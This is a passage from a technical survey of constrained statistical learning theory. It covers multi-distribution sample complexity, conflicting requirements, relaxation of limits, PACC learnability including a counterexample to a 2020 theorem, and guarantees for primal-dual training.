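In on-demand sampling, a learner must wait for one round of data before ordering the next. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, ask how many rounds are needed to get the saving in examples. When some predictor in the class is perfect on all k distributions (V = 0), they show that r rounds are enough with about (d·k^(2/r) + k)/ε examples, and that about d·k^(1/r)/r are necessary. A single round requires dk/ε examples, while about log k rounds reduce this to (d + k)/ε.

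Their proof of the lower bound uses a family of problems in which the learner can't tell beforehand which distributions are difficult. Take d = 1,000 and k = 100, and suppose that one distribution needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each and the other 89 need 10 each. Leaving constants aside, a learner with three rounds draws 10 examples from each of the 100 distributions, then 100 from each of the 11 not yet learned, then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, it can draw 10 from each distribution and then 1,000 from each of the remaining 11, which takes 12,000 examples, or draw 100 from each and then 1,000 from the last one, which takes 11,000.

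When no predictor is perfect, they reach the (d + k)/ε² rate in about √k rounds. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues takes about log(k)/ε² rounds, which grows quickly as ε shrinks. It is not known whether far fewer than √k rounds could be enough.

In medicine the scans may be plentiful and the specialist's time scarce, so the number of labels matters more than the number of inputs. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, let the learner see inputs freely and choose which ones to have labelled. If V is at most ε/100, about θ(d + k)·ln(1/ε) labels are enough. Here θ is the disagreement coefficient, which is small when predictors that are nearly as good as the best one disagree on only a few inputs. At ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε) is 4.6, whereas 1/ε is 100. For larger V the bound becomes

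θ(d + k)·(ln(1/ε) + V²/ε²) + kV/ε².

A small θ does not reduce the last term, and they prove that no algorithm restricted to returning a predictor from the class can avoid this term.

Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study labels that are sometimes wrong but never mostly wrong. One classifier in the class is the best possible on all k distributions, and at each input the label disagrees with it with probability at most η, where η is below ½. For a single distribution with fixed η, this kind of noise is nearly harmless, since about d/ε examples are enough. One might expect (d + k)/ε for k distributions. Instead, at a noise rate of ¼, they prove a lower bound of about

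d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε),

even when the learner may return a different classifier for each distribution. With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 100,000 and the second is a million. The expense comes from checking. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 examples, and the learner has to do it for each distribution, unless d is so small that learning every distribution separately is cheaper. The same paper shows a further cost of about k√d/ε when the classifier must come within ε of the best error on each distribution and nobody knows what that best error is.

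This result matters for constraints because verifying a limit is the same kind of check. Sharing data between distributions can make it easier to find a predictor, but checking each limit still requires data from its own distribution.

### When requirements conflict

All these rates measure the distance to V, and V may be far above the limit that somebody wants. Suppose the same input x occurs under both D₁ and D₂, and is the only input there is. Label 1 has probability 0.9 under D₁ and 0.1 under D₂. A predictor that answers 1 with probability p has the error rates

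R₁ = 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p,

R₂ = 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The errors R₁ and R₂ sum to 1 for every p. A limit of 0.2 on either error alone is easy to meet, since answering 1 gives R₁ = 0.1 and answering 0 gives R₂ = 0.1. Meeting both limits would require a sum of at most 0.4, which is impossible even with more data or a larger network. The larger of the two errors is smallest at p = ½, where it is 0.5. A predictor that always gives the same answer has an error of 0.9 on one of the distributions.

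The conflict is milder when it affects only some of the inputs. Suppose contradictory inputs like x make up a share s of both distributions and a predictor can get everything else right. Its errors on the two distributions then sum to s, so limits of 0.2 on each are compatible as long as s is at most 0.4. Pointwise requirements conflict even if the distributions share only one such input. If the same prompt appears with positive probability among both the harmful and the benign prompts, no model can refuse it with probability at least 0.9 and also at most 0.1.

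A fixed predictor also has more options when there are many different inputs. If D₁ and D₂ contain the same inputs with opposite labels, it can predict 1 on half of them and 0 on the other half, which gives an error of 0.5 on both distributions without randomising. The hardness proof by Larsen and colleagues uses many such pairs of distributions on overlapping groups of inputs. A fixed predictor then needs a labelling that splits every group in half, and finding one is a known hard problem.

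Adding an input feature sometimes removes the conflict. If the input recorded which distribution each case came from, a predictor could answer 1 for cases from D₁ and 0 for cases from D₂, with an error of 0.1 on each distribution. Such a feature may be easy to add when the distributions are two hospitals, but it may be unlawful to use when they are two ethnic groups.

Requirements that are only just compatible also cause trouble. With D₁ alone and a limit of 0.1, the predictor that always answers 1 is feasible but has no margin. If 11% of the labels in a sample are 0, that predictor has a sample error of 0.11 and every other predictor does worse, so the sample problem has no solution although the true problem has one. A limit of 0.13 would leave a margin of 0.03 for such sampling variation. Strict feasibility requires a margin of this kind, and with several distributions a single predictor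 must have one on all of them.

### Relaxing the limits

People who write requirements rarely know in advance whether one predictor can meet them all. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which limits the forecasting error at each future time step separately, notes that if the limits are too tight, there may be no setting of the model's parameters that satisfies them. People usually respond by loosening some limits by hand and training again.

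Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon automate this for average limits, with the same device as the allowances for single examples under pointwise limits. Each limit cᵢ rises to cᵢ + uᵢ, where the relaxation uᵢ is zero or positive, at a price h(u). Training then solves

minimum over f and u ≥ 0 of E₀[ℓ₀] + h(u), subject to Rᵢ(f) ≤ cᵢ + uᵢ for every i.

The penalty on the relaxation u must be zero at u = 0, increase with every uᵢ and be convex, so that each further relaxation adds at least as much penalty as the one before. Training loosens each limit until its multiplier μᵢ, the rate at which loosening improves the objective, falls to the rate at which the penalty grows with uᵢ. This balance is called a resilient equilibrium, and it provably exists when the best objective value is a convex function of u. For the penalty (β/2)u², the balance gives uᵢ = μᵢ/β. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of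 Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives this result for a network in which each layer must lower the average loss by a set fraction.

The earlier problem of minimising (θ − 4)² subject to θ² ≤ 1 shows the effect. If the limit is relaxed to 1 + u, the best θ is √(1 + u) and the multiplier is 4/√(1 + u) − 1.

| Price of relaxing | Relaxation u | New limit | Multiplier | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
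| Prohibitive | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 5u² | 0.26 | 1.26 | 2.57 | 8.29 |
| u²/2 | 1.52 | 2.52 | 1.52 | 5.82 |
| None | 15 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The method also returns an answer when the limits conflict. In the problem with R₁ + R₂ = 1 and limits of 0.2, the relaxations must add up to at least 0.6. Minimizing only the penalty u₁² + u₂² raises each limit by 0.3, so both errors are 0.5. If the penalty is instead 3u₁² + u₂², u₁ is 0.15 and u₂ is 0.45, so the errors are 0.35 and 0.65. Whoever sets the penalty decides how to divide the relaxation, because no data can determine which division is right.

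The theory requires a predictor to be strictly feasible only after some finite relaxation of the limits, and such a relaxation always exists when the losses are bounded. If the penalty on the relaxations uᵢ is linear, Σᵢ γᵢuᵢ, the problem reduces to the ordinary penalty method with fixed weights γᵢ, provided that no loss ends up below its original limit. With a nonlinear penalty, the effective weights depend on how hard each limit is to meet.

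One objection is that a predictor trained with relaxed requirements satisfies a different requirement from the one specified. Hounie and colleagues warn that relaxing too much can be as harmful as relaxing too little. Their experiment with federated learning, in which many clients train one model without handing over their data, partly supports the objection. The experiment limited how far each client's loss could exceed the average over clients. This limit was relaxed most for clients with many examples from rare classes, the same clients it protected. Hounie and colleagues then sorted the clients by accuracy and compared equal ranks with and without relaxation. In one setting on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, relaxation improved accuracy at 92% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, but the largest drop at any rank was 23.3 points.

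The reply is that no predictor can satisfy incompatible limits, so some must be relaxed, and it is better to know which ones and by how much. *Resilient Control* (2020), which develops the same idea for control systems, accepts that the method may violate requirements most of the time but argues that it does so "in a parsimonious manner". Users can also inspect the values of uᵢ after training. Some requirements are also mistaken. In the experiments with digits, the researchers built one kind of variation, such as shifts, into the data and then demanded robustness to several kinds. Training relaxed the limits much more for the kinds that the data did not contain. Test accuracy on shifted digits was 95.21% with relaxation, 93.74% with the original limits and 94.64% with no limits.

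This reply is convincing when limits conflict, but weaker when they can all be met and doing so only worsens the objective. A limit of 1 was attainable in the table above, yet a penalty of u²/2 raised it to 2.52. Any penalty that starts out flat, as a quadratic one does, relaxes every limit with a positive multiplier, because the first small relaxation adds almost nothing to the penalty and improves the objective. A penalty that is steep enough from the start avoids this. With h(u) = 4u, the limit in that example stays at 1 because relaxing it never improves the objective by more than 3 per unit, while a conflict would still force a relaxation. Choosing the slope requires some idea of how large the multipliers will be. If the limit is a legal one, a positive uᵢ indicates only that this model, with these data, has not met it, and does not make exceeding it permissible.

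## What it means for a learned predictor to be feasible

A finite sample cannot show that a predictor meets a limit exactly under an unknown distribution. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore work with approximate feasibility, which they define separately for the two kinds of constraint. For a tolerance ε, a predictor φ approximately satisfies an expectation constraint if

Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + ε,

and a pointwise constraint if

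ℓⱼ(φ(x), y) ≤ cⱼ for every (x, y) in some set Kⱼ that has probability at least 1 − ε under Dⱼ.

The tolerance ε is an amount of loss in the expectation constraint and a share of cases in the pointwise constraint. With a limit of 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the average loss may be as high as 0.25 under the expectation constraint, while up to 5% of cases may exceed 0.2 by any amount under the pointwise constraint. So a predictor that approximately satisfies a pointwise constraint meets only a chance constraint with α = ε. More data can shrink ε but generally cannot bring it to zero.

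Both conditions apply only to the named distribution, so feasibility under D₁ implies nothing about feasibility under a new distribution or under D₂ in the same problem. Suppose a group makes up 1% of D₁, and a predictor has a loss of 1 on that group and 0.1 on everyone else. Its average loss under D₁ is 0.109, which is within an average limit of 0.11, and it violates a pointwise limit of 0.2 with probability 1%. It is therefore approximately feasible for both constraints at ε = 0.01. If the same group makes up 30% of another hospital's patients, the average loss there is 0.37 and the violation probability is 30%.

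### The sample problem as a learning rule

In Chamon and Ribeiro's definition, a class H is PACC learnable if, for every ε, every δ and every choice of distributions, N(ε, δ) examples from each distribution are enough to find a predictor φ̂ that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is approximately feasible for every constraint and satisfies

E₀[ℓ₀(φ̂(x), y)] ≤ P★ + ε.

This is the PAC condition with the constrained optimum P★ in place of the unconstrained one. The probability δ refers to the draw of the training samples, whereas the ε in a pointwise constraint refers to new cases. "Every choice of distributions" must mean every choice for which some predictor is feasible, since otherwise the learner may have no approximately feasible predictor to return.

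The obvious learning rule is to solve the sample problem with the original limits. Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper states that if the losses are bounded and H is PAC learnable with VC dimension d, any solution of the sample problem is a PACC solution once each sample has about (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. If so, the requirements would not change the order of the number of examples needed.

Chamon and colleagues later gave a counterexample with only two candidate predictors. Both have the form θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where (θ₁, θ₂) is either (1, 1) or (1, 0). Let τ be uniform between −½ and ½, and α uniform between 0 and ¼.

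- The objective is the average size of y(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂), ignoring its sign. Under D₀, half the cases have x = (τ, −τ) and y = −1, and the other half have x = (0, α) and y = 1.
- Both constraints limit the average of y(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂) itself. Under D₁, x = (−1, τ), y = 1 and the limit is −1. Under D₂, x = (−τ, 1), y = 1 and the limit is 1.

Write τ̄ for the mean of the sampled values of τ.

| Quantity | Predictor (1, 1) | Predictor (1, 0) |
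|---|---|---|
| Mean loss on the cases (τ, −τ) | 0 | 1/4 |
| Mean loss on the cases (0, α) | 1/8 | 0 |
| True objective | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| True average under D₁ (limit −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Sample average under D₁ | −1 + τ̄ | −1 |
| True average under D₂ (limit 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Sample average under D₂ | 1 − τ̄ | −τ̄ |

Both predictors are feasible, so the optimum is (1, 1) and P★ = 1/16. On the sample, (1, 1) meets the limit for D₁ only if τ̄ ≤ 0 and the limit for D₂ only if τ̄ ≥ 0. It therefore meets both only if τ̄ = 0, which has probability zero. The predictor (1, 0) always meets both limits, so the sample problem returns it however large the sample is, and its true objective is twice the optimum. Because of this excess of 1/16, the rule fails the PACC condition for every ε below 1/16. (Chamon and colleagues put the leftover error at 3/8, but their figures give 1/16.) Without the constraints the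 problem is easy, because minimising the sample objective picks (1, 1) with probability approaching 1.

The failure is almost certain only because both constraint samples use the same draws of τ. If the samples are independent, with means τ̄₁ and τ̄₂, the events τ̄₁ ≤ 0 and τ̄₂ ≥ 0 each have probability ½ by symmetry, so (1, 1) satisfies both limits with probability ¼. Sampling noise still excludes it the rest of the time, however large the samples are, so the counterexample does not depend on the shared draws. Even the constraint on D₁ alone would exclude the better predictor half the time.

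### What survives of the 2020 theorem

The error is in the optimality half of the proof. The usual PAC argument requires that the learner could have chosen the best predictor. In the sample problem, this holds only if the best predictor also satisfies the sampled constraints. Chamon and Ribeiro claim in their appendix that approximate optimality follows "immediately" from uniform convergence, but they never check this condition. When a constraint affects the solution, the best predictor typically meets the limit with equality, so its sample average for that constraint exceeds the limit about half the time.

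The damage depends on which other predictors are in the class. In the earlier problem of minimising (θ − 4)² subject to θ² ≤ 1, sampling noise that lowers the limit to 0.99 rules out θ = 1, but θ ≈ 0.995 is still allowed and raises the objective by only 0.03. In the counterexample, the only alternative is much worse.

The feasibility half of the proof is sound, given uniform convergence. For an expectation constraint, a solution of the sample problem has an average loss of at most cᵢ on the sample, so its true average loss is at most cᵢ + ζ. For a pointwise constraint, the proof applies uniform convergence to the loss that equals 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere. The solution has no violations on the sample, so its violation probability is at most ζ.

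Uniform convergence is a stronger premise than the one the theorem states. For binary classification with the 0–1 loss, PAC learnability is equivalent to finite VC dimension, which gives uniform convergence. For other losses, Chamon and colleagues note that uniform convergence is sufficient for PAC learnability but not necessary in general. The theorem should therefore be restricted to classes that have uniform convergence for every loss in the problem and for the zero-or-one count of violations.

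The converse claim, that every PACC-learnable class is PAC learnable, also needs care because PACC learning compares the predictor with P★, which may be far worse than the best unconstrained value. Chamon and colleagues derive the implication by setting every limit to the largest possible loss, so the constraints exclude nothing. One reviewer of Chamon and Ribeiro's NeurIPS paper asked in what precise sense PAC and PACC learning are equivalent, but none of the published reviews points out the gap in the proof.

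### Loosening the sample constraints

The natural repair is to give each sampled average some slack,

(1/Nᵢ) Σₙ ℓᵢ(φ(xₙ), yₙ) ≤ cᵢ + ξ,

with ξ at least as large as the uniform convergence error ζ. The true optimum then passes with high probability, because its sample average is at most cᵢ + ζ. In the counterexample, ξ = 0.01 lets (1, 1) pass for about 27% of samples of size 100 and more than 99.9% of samples of size 10,000.

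With ξ = ζ, the usual steps bound the learned predictor's objective by P★ + 2ζ and its true averages by cᵢ + 2ζ. So a class with uniform convergence is PACC learnable in the one-sided sense of 2020, with a sample size that does not depend on the distributions and without requiring strict feasibility. The equivalence theorem holds in this form, but with a different learning rule from the one in its statement.

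Stochastic programming, which is optimisation with random problem data, has the same difficulty. *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Programming with Equality Constraints* (2022) replaces requirements of the form E[g] = 0 with sample averages. It relaxes the sampled constraints by a positive amount δ_N, which it calls critical to its guarantees, and gives examples in which the sample problem is infeasible without this relaxation. An equality is the extreme case, since a sample average is rarely exactly zero. The two constraints in the counterexample together impose such an equality, τ̄ = 0, on (1, 1).

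Keeping the true average within cᵢ itself requires lowering the sample limit to cᵢ − ζ. In the earlier example with a thousand predictors and 8,478 examples, ζ is 0.025, so a true limit of 0.2 requires a sample limit of 0.175. The lower limit can worsen the objective, or leave no solution if every predictor is close to the limit.

### Two-sided optimality and near-PACC learning

A loosened sample problem may also admit predictors that are slightly infeasible and have a much lower objective than P★. The one-sided condition allows this, but Chamon and colleagues require the objective to be close to P★ from both sides. For expectation constraints, they define near-PACC learning by

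| E₀[ℓ₀(φ̂(x), y)] − P★ | ≤ ε₀ + ε and Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ̂(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + ε for every i.

PACC learning is the case ε₀ = 0.

The lower bound is hard to guarantee. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and there are two candidate predictors, A and B. A has a requirement average of 0.10 and an objective of 0.30. B has a requirement average of either 0.200 or 0.201 and an objective of 0.05. If B's average is 0.200, B is feasible and P★ = 0.05. If it is 0.201, only A is feasible and P★ = 0.30. A one-sided learner with ε = 0.01 may return B in both cases, because B exceeds the limit by at most 0.001. A two-sided learner must return B in the first case and A in the second.

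If the requirement is on an error rate, distinguishing 0.200 from 0.201 takes on the order of 160,000 examples, and distinguishing 0.200 from 0.2001 takes 16 million. For any fixed sample size, there are two cases so similar that every learner fails about half the time in at least one of them, so neither loosening nor any other rule can solve this problem. Without further assumptions about the problem, two-sided PACC learning is impossible even for some classes with two predictors if one sample size has to work for all distributions.

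Those assumptions have to bound how fast the best objective falls as the limits loosen. In the example, it falls by 0.25 when the limit rises by 0.001, a rate of 250. *AL-CoLe* (2025), which studies a method that adds a further penalty to the Lagrangian, uses such a bound in a two-sided proof. The learned predictor is feasible for the true problem with slightly relaxed limits, and the true optimum is feasible for the sample problem with slightly relaxed limits. The multipliers then bound how far each relaxation can move the objective. Chamon and colleagues point out that standard perturbation results provide such a bound for convex problems, but most modern models are not convex, and tight estimates of ξ are rarely available.

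The leftover error ε₀ instead allows for the difference between two classes of predictors, which more data do not remove. Chamon and Ribeiro had already used it in 2020, with a one-sided condition, for a learner that searches a limited class, such as networks of a given size, but is compared with the best predictor in a larger one. In both papers ε₀ affects only the objective, so the predictor still approaches feasibility as the number of samples grows. If ε₀ is as large as the largest possible loss, every predictor meets the condition on the objective and only feasibility is still required, so a near-PACC guarantee is informative only when ε₀ is small.

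The later definition also lets the sample size depend on the number of constraints m, because each constraint could be misjudged and the chances of this can add up. With a thousand predictors and an overall δ of 0.05, dividing δ equally among a hundred constraints raises the number of examples needed per distribution by only about 43%, since that number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

### Pointwise limits on a sample

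Pointwise constraints do not exclude the true optimum in this way. If a predictor satisfies the limit at almost every point of Dⱼ, then with probability one it satisfies the limit at every point of a finite sample. Boero and colleagues therefore call the sample problem a relaxation of the true one, since it keeps the limits only at the sampled points. The missing step in the 2020 proof is thus valid when all the constraints are pointwise. Boero and colleagues prove that the learned predictor's objective is at most P★ + 2ζ₀ and its violation probability is at most ζ_I, where ζ₀ and ζ_I are the uniform convergence errors for the objective and for the count of violations. The result does not require convexity.

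But the relaxation can make the objective look much better than it should. An example from the same paper minimises (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x, where x lies between 0 and 1 and can come arbitrarily close to 0. The constraint holds only if θ ≤ 0, so the optimum is θ = 0 and P★ = 1. The sample problem sets θ to the smallest sampled x.

| Distribution of x | Samples | Typical θ | Objective (P★ = 1) | Violation probability |
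|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.999 | 0.07% |
| P(x ≤ t) = exp(1 − 1/t) | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.07% |
| P(x ≤ t) = exp(1 − 1/t) | 1,000,000 | 0.066 | 0.87 | 0.00007% |

The typical values are medians. The exponential distribution produces values near 0 so rarely that even a million samples leave the objective 0.13 below P★. Yet the predictor is approximately feasible, and it passes the one-sided test easily because its objective is too low, not too high. Boero and colleagues therefore define PACC learning for pointwise constraints with both bounds,

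| E₀[ℓ₀(φ̂(x), y)] − P★ | ≤ ε and P(ℓ(φ̂(x), y) ≤ c) ≥ 1 − ε.

A user who only cares how often violations occur can accept θ = 0.12 with no disadvantage. For a user who needs the limit to hold everywhere, the solution's loss of 0.77 is too low an estimate, because meeting that requirement raises the loss to 1.

### Sample sizes that depend on the distributions

All these definitions require one sample size that works for every distribution. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) drop this requirement in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*. Their universal PACC learning, which is defined for expectation constraints and independent samples, lets the sample size depend on the distributions. For each fixed set of distributions, there must be some sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor is approximately feasible and its objective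 is at most P★ + ε.

| Definition | Constraints | Objective of the learned predictor | Sample size may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACC, 2020 | Average and pointwise | At most P★ + ε | ε, δ |
| Near-PACC, two-sided | Average | Within ε₀ + ε of P★ | ε, δ, number of constraints |
| PACC, pointwise and two-sided | Pointwise | Within ε of P★ | ε, δ |
| Universal PACC | Average | At most P★ + ε | ε, δ, the distributions |

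Their main reason is that theorems about multipliers assume strict feasibility. The required margin depends on the distributions and affects how much data a method needs. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the earlier guarantees are universal in this sense too, even where the definitions state a stronger guarantee. This is right for methods that rely on multipliers, but it does not apply to the loosened sample problem, which needs no margin to meet the one-sided definition. Rahimi and colleagues also prove that for the function classes they study, which can approximate almost any function, no single sample size works for all distributions, even without constraints.

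Universal learning would resolve the case of predictors A and B. For any fixed difference between B's average and the limit, enough data will show whether B is feasible.

Two other features make their notion of feasibility weaker than it may seem. The algorithm only has to produce "at least one" suitable predictor, because several predictors can minimise the Lagrangian at the best multipliers and some of them may be infeasible, as in the sine and cosine problem. In Rahimi and colleagues' near-PACC learning, the leftover error affects the constraints as well as the objective, so a predictor may exceed a limit by a fixed amount no matter how much data there is.

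With a universal guarantee, the user also cannot tell whether the sample is large enough, because the required size depends on unknown distributions. The user can still check feasibility after training by testing the predictor on fresh data. This test does not require uniform convergence, because the predictor is fixed beforehand. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the predictor's average loss is 0.18 on 10,000 fresh examples from D₁, its true average loss under D₁ is at most 0.193 with 95% confidence. If none of 10,000 fresh examples violates a pointwise limit, the violation probability is at most 0.03% with the same confidence. The user cannot test optimality this way, because P★ is unknown.

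## Guarantees for requirements that hold on average

For expectation constraints, learners usually solve the dual of the sample problem rather than the problem itself, because each step of solving the dual is ordinary training. Chamon and colleagues prove that the value of this dual problem is close to the true optimum P★. It is harder to establish whether training also returns a feasible predictor, and several later papers give partial answers.

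### The primal-dual algorithm

All multipliers μᵢ start at zero, and each round has three steps.

1. Train the predictor on the weighted loss, which is the sample average of ℓ₀ plus, for each constraint, μᵢ times the sample average of ℓᵢ.
2. Measure each constraint. The slack sᵢ is the sample average of ℓᵢ minus the limit cᵢ, so a positive slack is a violation.
3. Replace μᵢ with max(0, μᵢ + ηsᵢ), where η is a small step size.

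A violated constraint therefore gets more weight in the next round, and a constraint met with room to spare gets less. The third step moves the multipliers uphill on the dual function, which gives a lower bound on P★ for each choice of multipliers. This function is concave, so small steps lead close to its maximum.

With η = 0.3, the first round on the earlier problem of minimising (θ − 4)² subject to θ² ≤ 1 returns θ = 4 with a slack of 15, which raises μ to 4.5. The second returns θ = 0.73 with a slack of −0.47, which lowers μ to 4.36. Further rounds bring μ down to 3 and θ up to 1, the solution.

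In the sine and cosine problem, however, where sin x is limited to 0.5, the multiplier nearly settles but the predictor does not. With η = 0.12, μ rises by 0.06 a round to 1.02, then alternates between 0.96 and 1.02 indefinitely. Training returns x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit, when μ = 0.96, and x = 0 when μ = 1.02.

The theory assumes that step 1 gets within a known distance ρ of the smallest possible weighted loss. Nobody can check this for a neural network, because the minimum of a weighted sum of competing losses is unknown, unlike the case of a single training loss that reaches zero. Full training in every round would also take a lot of computation, so Chamon and colleagues update the multipliers once per pass through the data, and they acknowledge that their convergence guarantees then no longer apply. In their experiment with photographs altered by an attacker, the multiplier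 rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. Training took two to five times as many passes as training on altered images alone.

### What the theorem states

The main theorem compares P★ with D̂★, the optimal value of the dual problem on the samples. It assumes the following.

- Every loss lies between 0 and some B, and changes by at most M times the change in the predictor's output.
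- Uniform convergence holds for every loss, with error ζᵢ(Nᵢ, δ) for Nᵢ examples from Dᵢ.
- The class is rich. Any weighted average of its predictors, or limit of such averages, is within ν of a single predictor in the class, where ν is the average difference in output under each distribution.
- Some predictor meets every true limit with a margin of at least Mν + ξ, and some predictor meets every sampled limit with a margin of at least ξ.
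- Either all losses are convex in the predictor's output, or three conditions hold together: there are finitely many labels, no single input has positive probability given its label, and the set of averaged predictors is decomposable. A decomposable set contains every splice of its members, meaning a function that equals one member on some region and another member elsewhere.

Then, with probability at least 1 − (3m + 2)δ,

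|P★ − D̂★| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ̄),

and some minimiser f̂ of the sample Lagrangian at the best multipliers satisfies

Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f̂(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + ζᵢ(Nᵢ, δ) for every i.

Here ζ̄ is the largest of the sampling errors, and Δ is the largest of three sums of multipliers, one from the sample problem and two from versions of the true problem. Strict feasibility keeps Δ below B/ξ. At the strictly feasible predictor, each unit of multiplier lowers the Lagrangian by at least ξ, so very large multipliers would push the lower bound below its value at μ = 0 and could not maximize that bound.

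Each margin ζᵢ depends on the number of examples drawn from its own distribution. With the earlier formula for a thousand predictors and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.103 for a requirement distribution with 500 examples and 0.0103 for one with 50,000. The ratio is exactly ten because ζ shrinks as 1/√N. A limit of 0.2 guarantees a true average of at most 0.303 in the first case and 0.210 in the second. The theorem's formula for infinite classes has an extra logarithm, so for VC dimension 10 the margins are 0.39 and 0.049, a ratio of about eight.

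The error in the value depends on the distribution with the fewest examples. With Δ = 3 and Mν = 0.01, the bound is 0.08 if every distribution has 50,000 examples and 0.45 if one of them has only 500. A small minority group can therefore make the estimate of P★ unreliable, as well as weaken the guarantee for that group.

### The three steps of the proof

The first step shows that the duality gap is zero when the predictor may be any function in a rich enough space. For convex losses this is the classical result. For other losses the proof uses Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which applies to several non-atomic measures (measures that give no single point positive weight). For any share λ, the theorem provides one region that contains exactly that share of every measure. Using one predictor on that region and another elsewhere gives a combined predictor whose average losses are each λ times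 the first predictor's plus 1 − λ times the second's. The set of attainable averages is therefore convex even though the losses are not, so a straight line (or its counterpart in more dimensions) can touch it at the optimum, and the slope of that line gives the multipliers.

The sine and cosine problem shows the effect. Suppose x can depend on an input drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, instead of being a single number. Choosing x = π/2 for half of the inputs and x = 0 for the other half gives an average sine of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average cosine of 0.5, which equals the best lower bound. The gap of 0.37 therefore disappears.

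The second step accounts for using a network instead of an arbitrary function. The proof tightens every limit by Mν, solves the tightened problem in the rich space, and replaces the solution with the nearest network. The replacement changes each average by at most Mν, so the network meets the original limits. The replacement can worsen the objective by up to Mν, and tightening the limits can worsen it by up to Mν times the sum of the multipliers, for a total of at most (1 + Δ)Mν.

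The third step replaces the distributions with samples. For given multipliers, this changes the Lagrangian of every predictor by at most ζ̄ times one plus the sum of the multipliers, which adds (1 + Δ)ζ̄. This step comes after the move to the network because sampling first would require uniform convergence over the whole rich space, which generally does not hold.

### How well the assumptions fit neural networks

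Cross-entropy satisfies the first assumption if the network's scores are bounded, but the 0–1 loss does not because it jumps between 0 and 1. Limits on error rates therefore need a smooth substitute. Chamon and colleagues used a steep S-shaped curve in an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. They allowed each racial group's predicted reoffending rate to exceed the overall rate by at most one percentage point. On test data, the rate for African-Americans exceeded the overall rate by 1.5 points, compared with about 14 points without constraints.

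Uniform convergence holds for any network of fixed size, but the error bound may be too large to be useful. With 50,000 examples and a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a modern network, the formula gives a margin of about 15 for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Networks often do much better than such bounds indicate, but then the evidence for feasibility comes from fresh data rather than the theorem.

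Richness is plausible when the losses are convex. For networks with one hidden layer and a bound on the total size of the output weights, a classical approximation result shows that ν shrinks like one over the square root of the number of hidden units. For other losses, the assumptions conflict. A decomposable set that contains the constant scores 0 and 1 also contains every function that is 1 on some region and 0 elsewhere. Cutting the inputs into finer and finer stripes gives infinitely many such functions, any two of which differ on half of the inputs. A class within ν < ¼ of all of them would contain infinitely many functions that differ from one another by at least ½ − 2ν on average, which a finite VC dimension rules out. So ν is at least ¼, and with M = 1 the bound on the value is at least 0.25(1 + Δ) for any sample size. Rahimi and colleagues describe the same tension in general terms: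 duality without convexity needs a very large class, but generalisation needs a small one.

The assumption that no single input has positive probability suits continuous measurements. It fails for an application form with five yes-or-no questions, which has only 32 possible inputs, and for a fixed list of prompts. Adding a random number to each input would make the assumption hold, but the predictor would then be randomised.

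Strict feasibility depends more on the limits than on the network. One can look for evidence of it by training on the requirements alone and measuring on fresh data the margin between each average and its limit. The earlier counterexample with two predictors is not strictly feasible, because both predictors average exactly −1 under D₁, where the limit is also −1.

### The feasible minimiser may not exist

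The theorem's statement about constraints holds for some minimiser of the Lagrangian, but training may reach a different one. In the sine and cosine problem, one of the two minimisers is infeasible and the other has an objective well above P★, so the bound on |P★ − D̂★| does not bound the objective of the predictor a user would deploy.

With two or more constraints, there may be no feasible minimiser. Suppose there are two constraints, both with a limit of 0.2, and the class has three predictors.

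| Predictor | Objective | Requirement 1 | Requirement 2 | Lagrangian at μ₁ = μ₂ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The violations of A and B cancel, so their Lagrangians average 0.1 for any multipliers, and the lower bound cannot exceed 0.1. The multipliers in the table give a lower bound of 0.1, so they are optimal. The predictors that minimise the Lagrangian at these multipliers are A and B, but each breaks a limit by 0.1, and C is the only feasible predictor.

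This example satisfies all the assumptions of the theorem if each predictor outputs the same two numbers for every input, these numbers are the two requirement losses, and the objective is max(0.1, 0.3 − s/2), where s is their sum. The losses are convex, M is 1, ν is about 0.18, and C meets both limits with a margin of 0.2. Since the losses do not depend on the data, there is no sampling error, and the theorem would require an exactly feasible minimiser.

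The proof of feasibility by Chamon and colleagues mistakenly sets negative slacks to zero before averaging them. At the best multipliers, some weighted average of the minimisers' slacks is zero for every constraint with a positive multiplier. If slacks could not be negative, this would imply that some minimiser violates no constraint. But the actual slacks of A and B, (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), cancel. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, and Rahimi and colleagues state the averaging result without this change to the slacks. The feasibility conclusion still holds for a single constraint, since positive numbers cannot average to zero. The bound on the value still holds for any number of constraints because its proof does not set negative slacks to zero.

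### Drawing a predictor at random

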